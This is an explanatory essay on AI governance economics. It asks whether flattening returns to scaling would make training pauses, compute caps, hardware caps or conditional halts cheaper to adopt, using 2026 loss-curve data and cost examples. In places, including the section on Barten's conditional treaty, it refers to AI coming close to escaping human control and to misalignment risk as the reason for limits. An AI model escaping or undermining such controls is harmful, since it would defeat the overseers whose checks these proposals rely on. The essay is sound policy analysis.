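# Whether a Scaling Plateau Makes AI Pauses and Compute Limits Cheaper

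## Scaling, plateaus and the kinds of limit on AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, first learn by predicting text. For most of their history, developers have improved them partly by training larger models on more text, with more computer chips running for longer. Researchers, governments and lately the developers themselves have discussed limiting that growth, because a more capable model may also be more dangerous. One economic argument for limits is that if ever larger training runs yield little, forbidding them gives up little, so a pause or a ceiling on computing power ought to be easier to agree on.

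The argument depends on returns to scaling flattening, which is not happening at present. In late 2026, pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) is improving faster than in earlier years, and so is overall capability. It is still worth working out what would follow if returns did flatten, but that requires being specific about what would flatten and what a limit would forbid. Here, "plateau" means a state in which a tenfold larger training run adds little capability or value, except where looser uses of the word are being discussed.

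### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

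Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average over every token in the test text is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity; perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A loss of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means it was about 47%.

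In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found a regularity in how this number moves. Their plots, which the podcast CoRecursive reproduces, show loss falling as a power law in compute, data and parameters. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law, and for compute a common form is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the reducible loss, which more compute can shrink.

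Suppose that α is 0.05. Using ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%, and a thousand times by 29%. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute. If the first run uses one unit of compute and has a reducible loss of 1, the first tenfold step adds 9 units of compute and lowers the loss by 0.109, the second adds 90 units and lowers it by 0.097, and the third adds 900 units and lowers it by 0.086. The reduction per added unit of compute falls about elevenfold with each step, even though the scaling law still holds with the same α.

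Steadily diminishing returns are normal in scaling and are not evidence of a plateau. In a plateau, a larger run would have a higher loss than the trend from smaller runs predicts. The measured loss curve can also flatten as it nears the irreducible loss, the part that scaling cannot remove. If half the total loss is irreducible, a run ten times larger lowers the total by only about 5%.

The formula assumes a fixed training method. Algorithmic progress shifts the whole curve. It consists of better methods that reach a given capability with less compute, or reach capabilities that more compute alone would not. Researchers measure part of this progress with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If methods become ten times as efficient, a run with the same training compute has ten times the effective compute. Loss can therefore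 fall year after year even if no one uses more compute for training.

### From the 2024 reports to the 2026 loss curves

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that leading developers were getting less out of larger pretraining runs than they had hoped. Much of the coverage did not make clear whether those runs had missed the loss that scaling laws predicted, or had reached it but produced models that were disappointing in use. The reports are now two years old and out of date, but they had some basis.

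OpenAI's own figures partly support them. The company's chief scientist published its models' pretraining losses on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should adopt the measure as a shared basis for safety standards, and accepts that competitors will learn something from the numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Post-training follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

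AI capabilities kept improving quickly despite reports of a plateau in pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024, months before those reports. The best score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after that date as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several trend lines on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. Reasoning models were improving roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Those three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best, so the speed-up may be less general than it looks.

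Pretraining progress then sped up as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data points. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the old rate, the drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than six years.

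Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded twelve days after OpenAI by publishing its own loss curve in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The table draws on *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which reports both curves in detail and was published by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. For the first two OpenAI models, it also draws on overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so small gaps between the companies mean little.

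| Developer | Model | Year | Pretraining loss (developer's own scale) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI | internal model | Nov 2026 | 0.732 | – |
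| Anthropic | Claude 1 | 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | internal model | Nov 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Both curves are still falling. OpenAI's has steepened sharply over the past year. Anthropic's has steepened too, though less than 机器之心 suggests in describing a plunge in 2026. Anthropic's loss fell by roughly 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, by about 0.025 a year from then to Mythos Preview in April 2026, which had a loss of 0.250, and by about 0.043 a year from then to the internal model of November.

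*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. The table therefore does not show that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well as OpenAI's. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, and computer code has many stretches that are easy to predict. The unit matters just as much. If a model's total surprise over a passage is 100, it scores 1.0 per token when the software cuts the passage into 100 tokens and 0.8 when it cuts the same passage into 125, although the predictions are equally good. Even percentage falls are hard to compare, because the irreducible part of each company's loss is unknown.

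There are doubts about OpenAI's curve taken alone. Mowshowitz points out that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. That change came in 2024, however, and would not explain a bend in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, given that OpenAI concedes the test set is small.

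A more serious problem for judging compute limits is that both charts plot loss against time, so they don't show how much a tenfold larger run would reduce loss. Raschka takes OpenAI's curve as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but would still like to see it plotted against training FLOP. Larger training runs may not have been the main cause of the recent gains. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability over the past few years to better algorithms. The published record thus rules out a stall in pretraining but leaves the return to compute alone uncertain.

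### Four things people call a plateau

People who say that scaling has hit a plateau may mean that loss has stopped falling, that lower loss no longer brings more capability, that more capability no longer brings more value, or that the next training run would cost more than it earns. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

A halt in loss is the narrowest kind of plateau. The table shows two periods when loss barely changed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. OpenAI's o3 has practically the same loss as GPT-4o and scores 22 points higher. Neither case involved a much larger run that failed; the gains came from reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models of similar quality. But the figures do show that progress can be fast while loss stays flat. According to Faisal, Kaplan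 infers that a given loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, not the most.

Conversely, loss could keep falling without making models more useful. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and a model's last improvements might come on details that matter for no task. Scaling laws predict the average but not which skills appear at which loss, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to the effect that nobody on Earth foresaw that mapping. The 2026 data offer weak evidence of such a divergence. According to 机器之心, METR's analysts found that the fall in OpenAI's loss had sped up by a factor of four to ten since early in the year, without a comparable speed-up in the Epoch index. The evidence is weak because the index has no natural unit and nobody knows how many points a given drop in loss should produce. Pachocki, by contrast, reports that capabilities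 are still improving as loss falls. According to overfeed.news's summary of the post, groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Value can plateau while loss keeps falling and capability keeps rising. If a shop's AI assistant already answers every question customers ask, the shop won't pay more for a model that can also prove theorems. Other buyers might, so value is much less likely to plateau across the whole economy than in any one use. Value can also rise without any improvement in the model, as businesses learn how to use it.

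The last sense concerns whether a larger run is worth its cost. Suppose one run costs $1 billion, the next costs $10 billion, and the better model would bring in $6 billion of extra revenue. A sensible developer declines the larger run, even though loss, capability and value would all have improved as expected. Conversely, a larger run can pay for itself without lowering the loss. Developers can use more compute to reach the same loss by training a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. The decision also depends on what else the money could buy. For much of 2023 to 2025, post-training looked like the better purchase, but choosing it over a larger run did not show that larger runs fail. Finally, the decision depends on who is paying, since a run that loses money for a company may still be worthwhile for an army or a health service.

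### Kinds of limit

The proposed limits vary as much as the plateaus do. A pause halts the training of more capable models for a time or until some condition is met, and a moratorium is a pause imposed by law or treaty. Anthropic has begun a small voluntary pause. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the parameter files a thief would need to copy the model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also covers it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause covers only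 one stage of training at one company, which can reverse the decision.

The simplest compute cap sets a binding ceiling on each training run. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This is much stricter than California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both use a threshold a hundred times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP, and only to impose safety duties on developers, not to prohibit larger runs. With the assumed exponent of 0.05, cutting a run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP without changing methods would raise the reducible loss by about 26%. Because methods do change, *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a movable cap, which an international agency could lower to compensate for better algorithms or raise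 once it judged that to be safe.

A hardware cap limits the chips an actor may use, whatever they are used for. The closest detailed proposal is another part of the same draft treaty, under which member states would locate and consolidate existing AI chips and track new production. Inspectors would first determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. In practice, a hardware cap differs greatly from a cap on individual training runs, which lets a developer carry out a thousand runs just below the threshold and use unlimited compute for experiments and inference (running a finished model). A hardware cap limits the combined compute for all of these activities.

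A conditional halt is an agreement made now to stop training if a stated danger sign appears later. Pachocki's proposal comes close, with the level of loss as the sign. As quoted in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The commitment does not restrict anyone's immediate plans until a model approaches such a limit.

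## The argument that a plateau makes limits cheap

Spelled out in full, the economic argument for limits has five steps:

1. Larger training runs now yield little.
2. A limit costs what the forbidden runs would have yielded.
3. So the limit costs little.
4. Parties accept limits more readily the less the limits cost them.
5. So a plateau is a good time to agree on a limit.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 5 does not strictly follow from the others, because nothing before it mentions safety.

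### What each step needs

Premise 1 has to be about future training runs, because a limit forbids only runs that nobody has carried out yet. A disappointing run last year matters only as evidence about later ones, and returns have to stay low for as long as the limit lasts. "Yield" also has to mean value. The gains of 2024 and 2025 showed that a flat loss curve is not enough to establish the premise. The premise has little support as a description of late 2026. It is most defensible as a claim about economics. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue failed to follow, companies might cut their spending sharply. Training compute, which had been growing fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly.

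Premise 2 counts only the forbidden runs as a loss. It leaves out the cost of inspections, any harmless work the limit restricts by accident, and the chance that the plateau isn't real. It also needs a comparison with what developers would have done without the limit. If they would have skipped the larger runs anyway, forbidding those runs has no downside or benefit.

Premise 4 is true only if cost is a large part of what keeps the parties from accepting limits. They must also agree about the plateau. If American officials think scaling is finished and Chinese officials do not, only the Americans will see the limit as cheap. Distrust is a separate obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*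 (2026) models a pause between two rival countries and finds that cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a breakout (a secret or open departure from the agreement to gain a lead) costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. A plateau could increase that gain by reducing what each country gives up, but it could just as well decrease the gain, because a government that expects little from larger models may also see little danger in them.

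Step 5 compares adopting a limit during a plateau with adopting one at other times. A plateau is a good time only if the limit is worth having, the parties can enforce it, and waiting would be worse.

### A pause, a cap and a conditional halt

The argument changes with the kind of limit. The case for a pause needs the strongest form of premise 1, because a pause gives up the gains from better algorithms, better data and reinforcement learning along with the gains from scale. For that loss to be small, progress as a whole would have to stall, not just scaling. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that broad restrictions would forgo benefits of AI, and that most proposals therefore plan for the restrictions to end eventually.

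A compute cap fits the argument better because it forbids only the runs that are unproductive under premise 1 and lets developers improve models in other ways. But those other improvements also weaken the cap. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, even a ceiling below the compute developers commonly use would not pause AI, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

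The plateau argument can also conflict with the reasons for wanting a cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a threshold, on the grounds that total training compute is a key determinant of what a model can do. But Premise 1 is that adding more compute no longer does much. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that if capabilities improve without larger pretraining runs, laws that rely on the link between compute and capability could run into serious problems. An advocate can still hold both views by arguing that large runs are unproductive with today's methods but might become productive, and dangerous, with future ones. A cap set now would then serve as insurance, with little lost until someone found a better method, but much more lost once the cap started to matter.

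The conditional halt depends least on premise 1, because its signatories give up no training run today. If scaling has stalled, the danger sign may never appear. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, presents such promises as a compromise between people who expect a dangerous capability very soon and people who expect it very late or never. The second group might expect the commitment to require little more than running evaluations (tests of what a model can do). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had already made a similar case for company policies that tie further scaling to such tests. METR wanted these policies to appeal both to supporters of a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, with the proviso that the evaluations must be accurate enough.

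Otto Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, applied the idea to treaties in a November 2024 op-ed for TIME. Under Barten's Conditional AI Safety Treaty, countries including the United States and China would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had been reached. The treaty would not affect existing systems or future single-purpose ones, and developers could still build more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year. Barten accepts that many people find an immediate pause unpalatable because the missing pieces of human-level AI may take a long time to arrive. But Barten argues that the treaty must already be in place because a breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models,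 might close the gap within months. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* makes the same proposal to Washington and Beijing, and also says the treaty would affect development only if models came near to posing global threats.

The claim that a limit "costs nothing unless triggered" is slightly exaggerated, because someone has to pay for the evaluations and the inspectors. The claim also assumes that the trigger will go off in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rejects waiting because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, and controlling use is more invasive than controlling training.

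### A cheap limit may not be worth having

A limit can sacrifice little and be easy for governments to agree on without being worth having, as with a ban on building a bridge that nobody wants. A limit on AI is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs what it sacrifices. It is achievable if enough parties will sign and can check on one another. At best, the five steps give some reason to expect agreement and show that a limit would sacrifice little.

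A plateau may even weaken the case that a limit is worthwhile. *Against argument from overhang risk*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, is a defence of pauses, but it concedes that the less likely superintelligence is within the next few years, the less there is to gain from pausing for those years. (Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people.)

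RussellThor, a commenter on the post, put the chance that the current approach to language models was plateauing above 90%, and argued that this was a reason not to pause large runs. RussellThor saw the danger in a radically better design or better hardware, and listed three harms from capping models that turn out to be harmless. People who work on AI safety would lose credibility. The cap would create a false sense of security while someone developed a more dangerous design that needed much less training. Researchers would also lose the chance to study alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) in very large models. RussellThor preferred to delay chip factories, because five lost years of factory construction are harder to make up than lost time in software.

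The reply was that any embarrassment would come only after the pause had ended, which seemed acceptable, and that the worry about false security would count against almost any precaution. On research, it argued that someone who thinks language models are reaching a plateau has little reason to expect researchers to learn anything from much larger models that they can't learn from existing ones. RussellThor answered that the field would need its credibility later, and compared advocates of the cap to a fire safety expert who recommends a smoke alarm for the toilet but none for the kitchen.

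The reply is right, or nearly right, about research. If larger models would differ little from existing ones, both the lost lessons and the lost products would have little value. But the damage to credibility is greater the more harmless the forbidden models would have been, because the ban looks more foolish afterwards. Premise 2 leaves out this kind of harm, which grows as the forgone value falls.

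Another commenter raised a different drawback of limits, the overhang: unused compute and methods that build up under a limit and allow a sudden jump when it ends. If a pause lasts three years and chips go through three generations, each four times as good as the last, a dollar then buys 64 times as much compute. The commenter assumed an equal gain from algorithms, which raises the total to 4,096, and a doubling of spending each year, which raises it to about 32,000. The post's answer was that a pause would also reduce demand for chips, research and staff, so these inputs would not keep growing at the same rate. A lasting plateau would remove much of the worry about hardware and spending, which account for a factor of 512, but it would not reduce the factor of 64 from algorithms.

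In an online discussion of the campaign group PauseAI, one commenter cited a 2024 talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on the slowdown in pretraining. The commenter suggested that this kind of development had already "paused" itself for technical and economic reasons, and that campaigners should turn their attention to inference compute. The remark is badly out of date as a description of AI, but it raises a difficulty for the argument, because a cap prevents nothing if developers have already stopped voluntarily.

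The best answer is that a legal pause can continue after larger runs become profitable again, when a commercial pause would end. But the cap would then have most of its effect after the plateau, when it is no longer cheap. The exception would be a run that is unprofitable but still dangerous, such as one that produces a model useful mainly for breaking into computer systems. An army might pay for such a run even if companies would not, so a limit could be useful even during a commercial plateau.

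### Who has made the argument

Op-eds and campaign material imply the argument more often than they state it. The closest thing to an explicit version is about superintelligence and does not mention training runs. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, pointed out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the most vocal opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecast a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time.

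One of those opponents was Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, who had said that even human-level AI was not coming soon and nevertheless called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Krishnan was endorsing an objection from the policy writer Dean Ball that has little to do with forecasts. As Mowshowitz summarises it, stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, and that would be worse. Ball also doubted that existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". If Ball is right, the ban could do serious harm even if superintelligence is decades away, because the harm would come from its enforcement and vague boundaries. Mowshowitz denied that superintelligence and such an organisation were the only two choices, and defended the statement as a way of making opposition visible before anyone settles on a policy.

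Campaigners have mostly argued that AI is dangerous, not that a plateau makes limits cheap. When the press reported disappointing training runs in November 2024, Center for AI Policy's *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024) disputed the reports because nobody had disclosed how much more data and compute the new models had used. It argued that even if the reports were accurate, superintelligence would probably arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028, and Congress should hurry to use the extra years. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, written for British policymakers, argues from safety and public consent. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, makes a different argument about timing, which is that as algorithms improve and hardware shrinks, the resources needed to build superintelligence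 may within a few years become too small to monitor.

The 2026 calls for a slowdown also came during rapid progress. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework by late July, after what Axios called a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) links the debate inside OpenAI to a further burst of progress with GPT-6 Astra, and quotes Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Support for limits thus grew along with the value at stake. This does not refute premise 4, since alarm was also rising and the petition was not binding, but it suggests that fear can affect support for limits more than their cost does.

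Some commentators suspected a commercial motive. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the companies' calls amount to a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If that is the motive, premise 4 describes the companies fairly well, because they would be asking for limits on something they already wanted to do less of.

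### Which step each objection attacks

The main objections bear on different steps, so an answer to one may leave the others standing.

| Objection | Step under attack |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and overall capability are improving faster, so there is no plateau to exploit | 1 |
| Capability also comes from post-training and inference compute | 1 for a pause; 5 for a cap on training runs |
| A limit can forgo a great deal even when recent returns look low | 2, and so 3 |
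| Opponents who say that scaling has stalled still expect limits to cost a fortune | 2, and so 3 |
| Rival states hold back out of distrust and fear of losing a lead | 4 |
| States may have given up weapons for reasons other than their low value | 4 |
| Firms resist limits even when returns fall | 4 |
| A limit may protect the leaders and put most of the cost on those catching up | 4 |
| A cheap limit may prevent no harm | 5 |
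| A cap may push researchers towards better algorithms | 5 |

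## What value a compute limit forgoes

Under Premise 2, a compute limit forgoes the value that the forbidden training runs would have produced. Programmers, doctors and shops can go on using existing models, so the limit gives up only what larger models would have added. Arguments about pauses often use a much larger figure, the value of AI as a whole.

### Total, average and marginal value

The total value of AI is what it is worth each year compared with having no AI. It is larger than developers' revenue because it includes what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Average value is total value divided by the number of tenfold increases in training compute that produced it. Marginal value, the figure that matters for a cap, is what the next tenfold increase would add.

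The three can differ widely. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or four tenfold steps. Suppose those steps made AI worth $800 billion a year. The average step was then worth $200 billion, but the next might add $100 billion, or only $5 billion. If it would add only $5 billion, using the average to value the forbidden step would overstate the cost of a cap by a factor of forty.

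*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured the value of having AI at all and of having a larger model. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked on realistic tasks, such as evaluating vendor contracts, with one of thirteen language models or with none. Access to a model raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Base pay was fixed per task, so this means participants finished in roughly 45% less time. A tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time by only 6.3%. In an earlier paper of the same title, Merali (2024) found a larger effect among 300 professional translators, who worked 12.3% faster for each tenfold increase.

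If people do $1 trillion of paid work a year with AI's help, even a 6.3% saving in time is worth about $63 billion a year.

The experiments probably understate what larger models add today. Participants in the 2025 study used ordinary chatbots with limited access to tools, and the participants were partly the bottleneck. The models' own output improved with training compute, but the work people produced with the models' help did not. Agents that finish long tasks alone remove some of that bottleneck.

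Merali also found that task times fell by about 8% with each year of progress in frontier models, and attributed 56% of the drop to compute and 44% to better algorithms. A cap on larger training runs gives up only the share that comes from compute.

### A two-year cap in numbers

Suppose that frontier training compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, and a cap holds it constant for two years. The cap then prevents a 16-fold increase, which equals about 1.2 tenfold increases, since log₁₀ 16 is about 1.2. By the end of the two years, the cap costs about $120 billion a year if each tenfold increase is worth $100 billion a year, or about $6 billion a year if each is worth $5 billion a year.

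The growth rate affects the cost much less than the value of a step does. Epoch AI puts actual growth at fivefold a year, which makes the forbidden increase 25-fold, or 1.4 steps. That raises the two costs only to $140 billion and $7 billion, whereas the choice between the two step values changes the cost by a factor of twenty.

These are yearly rates at the end of the cap. Because the loss builds up from zero, the total over the two years is also about $120 billion or $6 billion. The losses after the cap ends can be larger. If developers return at once to the compute they would otherwise have used, the loss stops. If they resume fourfold growth from the old level, they stay two years behind, and the loss continues at $120 billion a year for as long as a step remains that valuable. Rapid catch-up therefore lowers the cost of a cap, but it is also what makes an overhang dangerous.

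A cap also saves developers the money they would have spent on the forbidden runs. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the $500 million that the International AI Safety Report gave for a frontier run would grow to about $6 billion in two years. In the low-value case, a year of benefits from that run would only equal its cost, so forbidding it would lose almost nothing if a newer model replaced it within a year. In the high-value case, the saving would be only a twentieth of the benefits lost in a year.

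In theory, a compute limit can raise welfare. In the numerical example in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), competing owners install so much AI capacity that the last unit adds 0.141 units of utility for society and takes away 0.200. Cutting capacity by about 14% gives the highest welfare, because lower installation costs and lower risk outweigh the lost production. Deeper cuts reduce welfare. The result depends on the model's set-up, and in a version with two sectors, more capacity can be better.

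### Costs the example leaves out

Forgone gains from larger models are one downside of a compute limit. Only some of the others shrink as returns to scaling fall. The downsides also depend on whether the limit covers just training runs or all use of chips.

| Cost | Cap on training runs in a plateau | Hardware cap in a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from larger models | Small | Small |
| Learning whether returns are really flat | Remains until the evidence is strong | Remains until the evidence is strong |
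| Idle hardware | Small, because the chips have other uses | Large if the cap forbids those uses |
| Monitoring | Mostly remains | Mostly remains |
| Delayed medicines and similar benefits | Small, with rare exceptions | Possibly large |
| Less use of existing models | Small if the rule is narrow | Large |

Learning whether scaling has plateaued is most valuable when nobody is sure. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the next tenfold step is worth $5 billion and a 20% chance that it is worth $100 billion, for an expected value of $24 billion. If the step costs $40 billion, no developer would take it without knowing more. A cheaper trial run that revealed the step's value would have a 20% chance of leading to a $60 billion gain. The trial is therefore worth up to $12 billion, even though it will probably show that the step isn't worth its cost.

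Investors are likely to proceed this way. Epoch AI argues that they will prefer to expand compute tenfold at a time and check the payoff each time, because a thousandfold expansion would probably cost at least a thousand times more. If the chance of a $100 billion step falls to 1%, the trial is worth only $0.6 billion. But a cap forbids the runs that would justify an estimate that low. Smaller runs can supply some of the evidence, and a government could license a single supervised run above the cap.

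A limit can also outlast the plateau. Suppose returns stay flat for two years, then a new method makes each step above the cap worth $100 billion a year, and the cap stays in place for two more years. By the end, the cap blocks 2.4 steps and costs $240 billion a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire, including a brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban.

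Idle chips lose value quickly. Epoch AI reports that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a buyer could match $10 billion of chips for about $4.5 billion two years later. But a cap on training runs need not leave many chips idle. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute, and the company could have used those chips to serve customers or run experiments instead. In a plateau, the chips would have lost much of their value for training even without a cap.

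Monitoring costs do not fall in proportion to the value of the forbidden runs, because inspectors still have to count the same chips and visit the same data centres. They may even rise over time. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, installed compute keeps growing, so a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner and the other side has less time to respond. Deterring a breakout then takes more monitoring. In the main example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months. It would last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, and would never start if monitoring cost twice as much. A plateau would slow the rise in monitoring, because extra chips would help a secret project less, but inspections would still be needed.

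The most important benefits that a compute limit delays are medicines. In a plateau, a larger model adds little capability, so it would usually bring few new treatments, but it could occasionally bring an important one. If a larger model had a 1% chance of finding a drug that saved 50,000 lives a year, a two-year delay would result in 1,000 additional expected deaths. However, Bostrom notes that many medical innovations need extensive clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. Where existing models can already help find a treatment, trials may delay it more than a shortage of training compute does.

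### Limits on hardware and on building

A limit on chips can cost much more than a limit on training runs, because existing models need chips to run and demand for those models can grow even if no better one ever appears. In the example, suppose that wider use of existing models would raise the total value of AI from $800 billion to $1.2 trillion a year within two years, and that half of the increase needs chips that a hardware cap forbids. By the end of the two years, the hardware cap costs $200 billion a year on top of the $6 billion from larger models, while a cap on training runs alone costs only the $6 billion.

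A general hardware cap would affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier training. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs, so the cap would reach cloud customers and smaller developers. It would also slow robotics, because engineers train robots partly in simulations that run on the same kinds of chips.

A halt to data centre building has a delayed effect. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI estimates four to five years for a new cutting-edge chip factory. If a two-year halt applies only to new projects, data centres already under construction still open, and the shortage comes in the third and fourth years, after the halt has ended. Governments that adopted the halt because returns looked flat would therefore have to predict returns, and demand for existing models, several years ahead.

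*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much value customers lose when a lab diverts chips from serving them. In this second model, a single lab divides growing compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Under one policy, the lab first puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its normal development path from the start, which uses a smaller share of its chips because the stock has grown, and gives the rest to safety research. Customers lose the whole value of the service for two years and 13% of its value over five years, while the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. If safety research is more productive, customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value under a version with 7.5 months of initial safety work. The risk figures come from forecasters' judgments, not measurements, so they illustrate the trade-off without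 estimating it.

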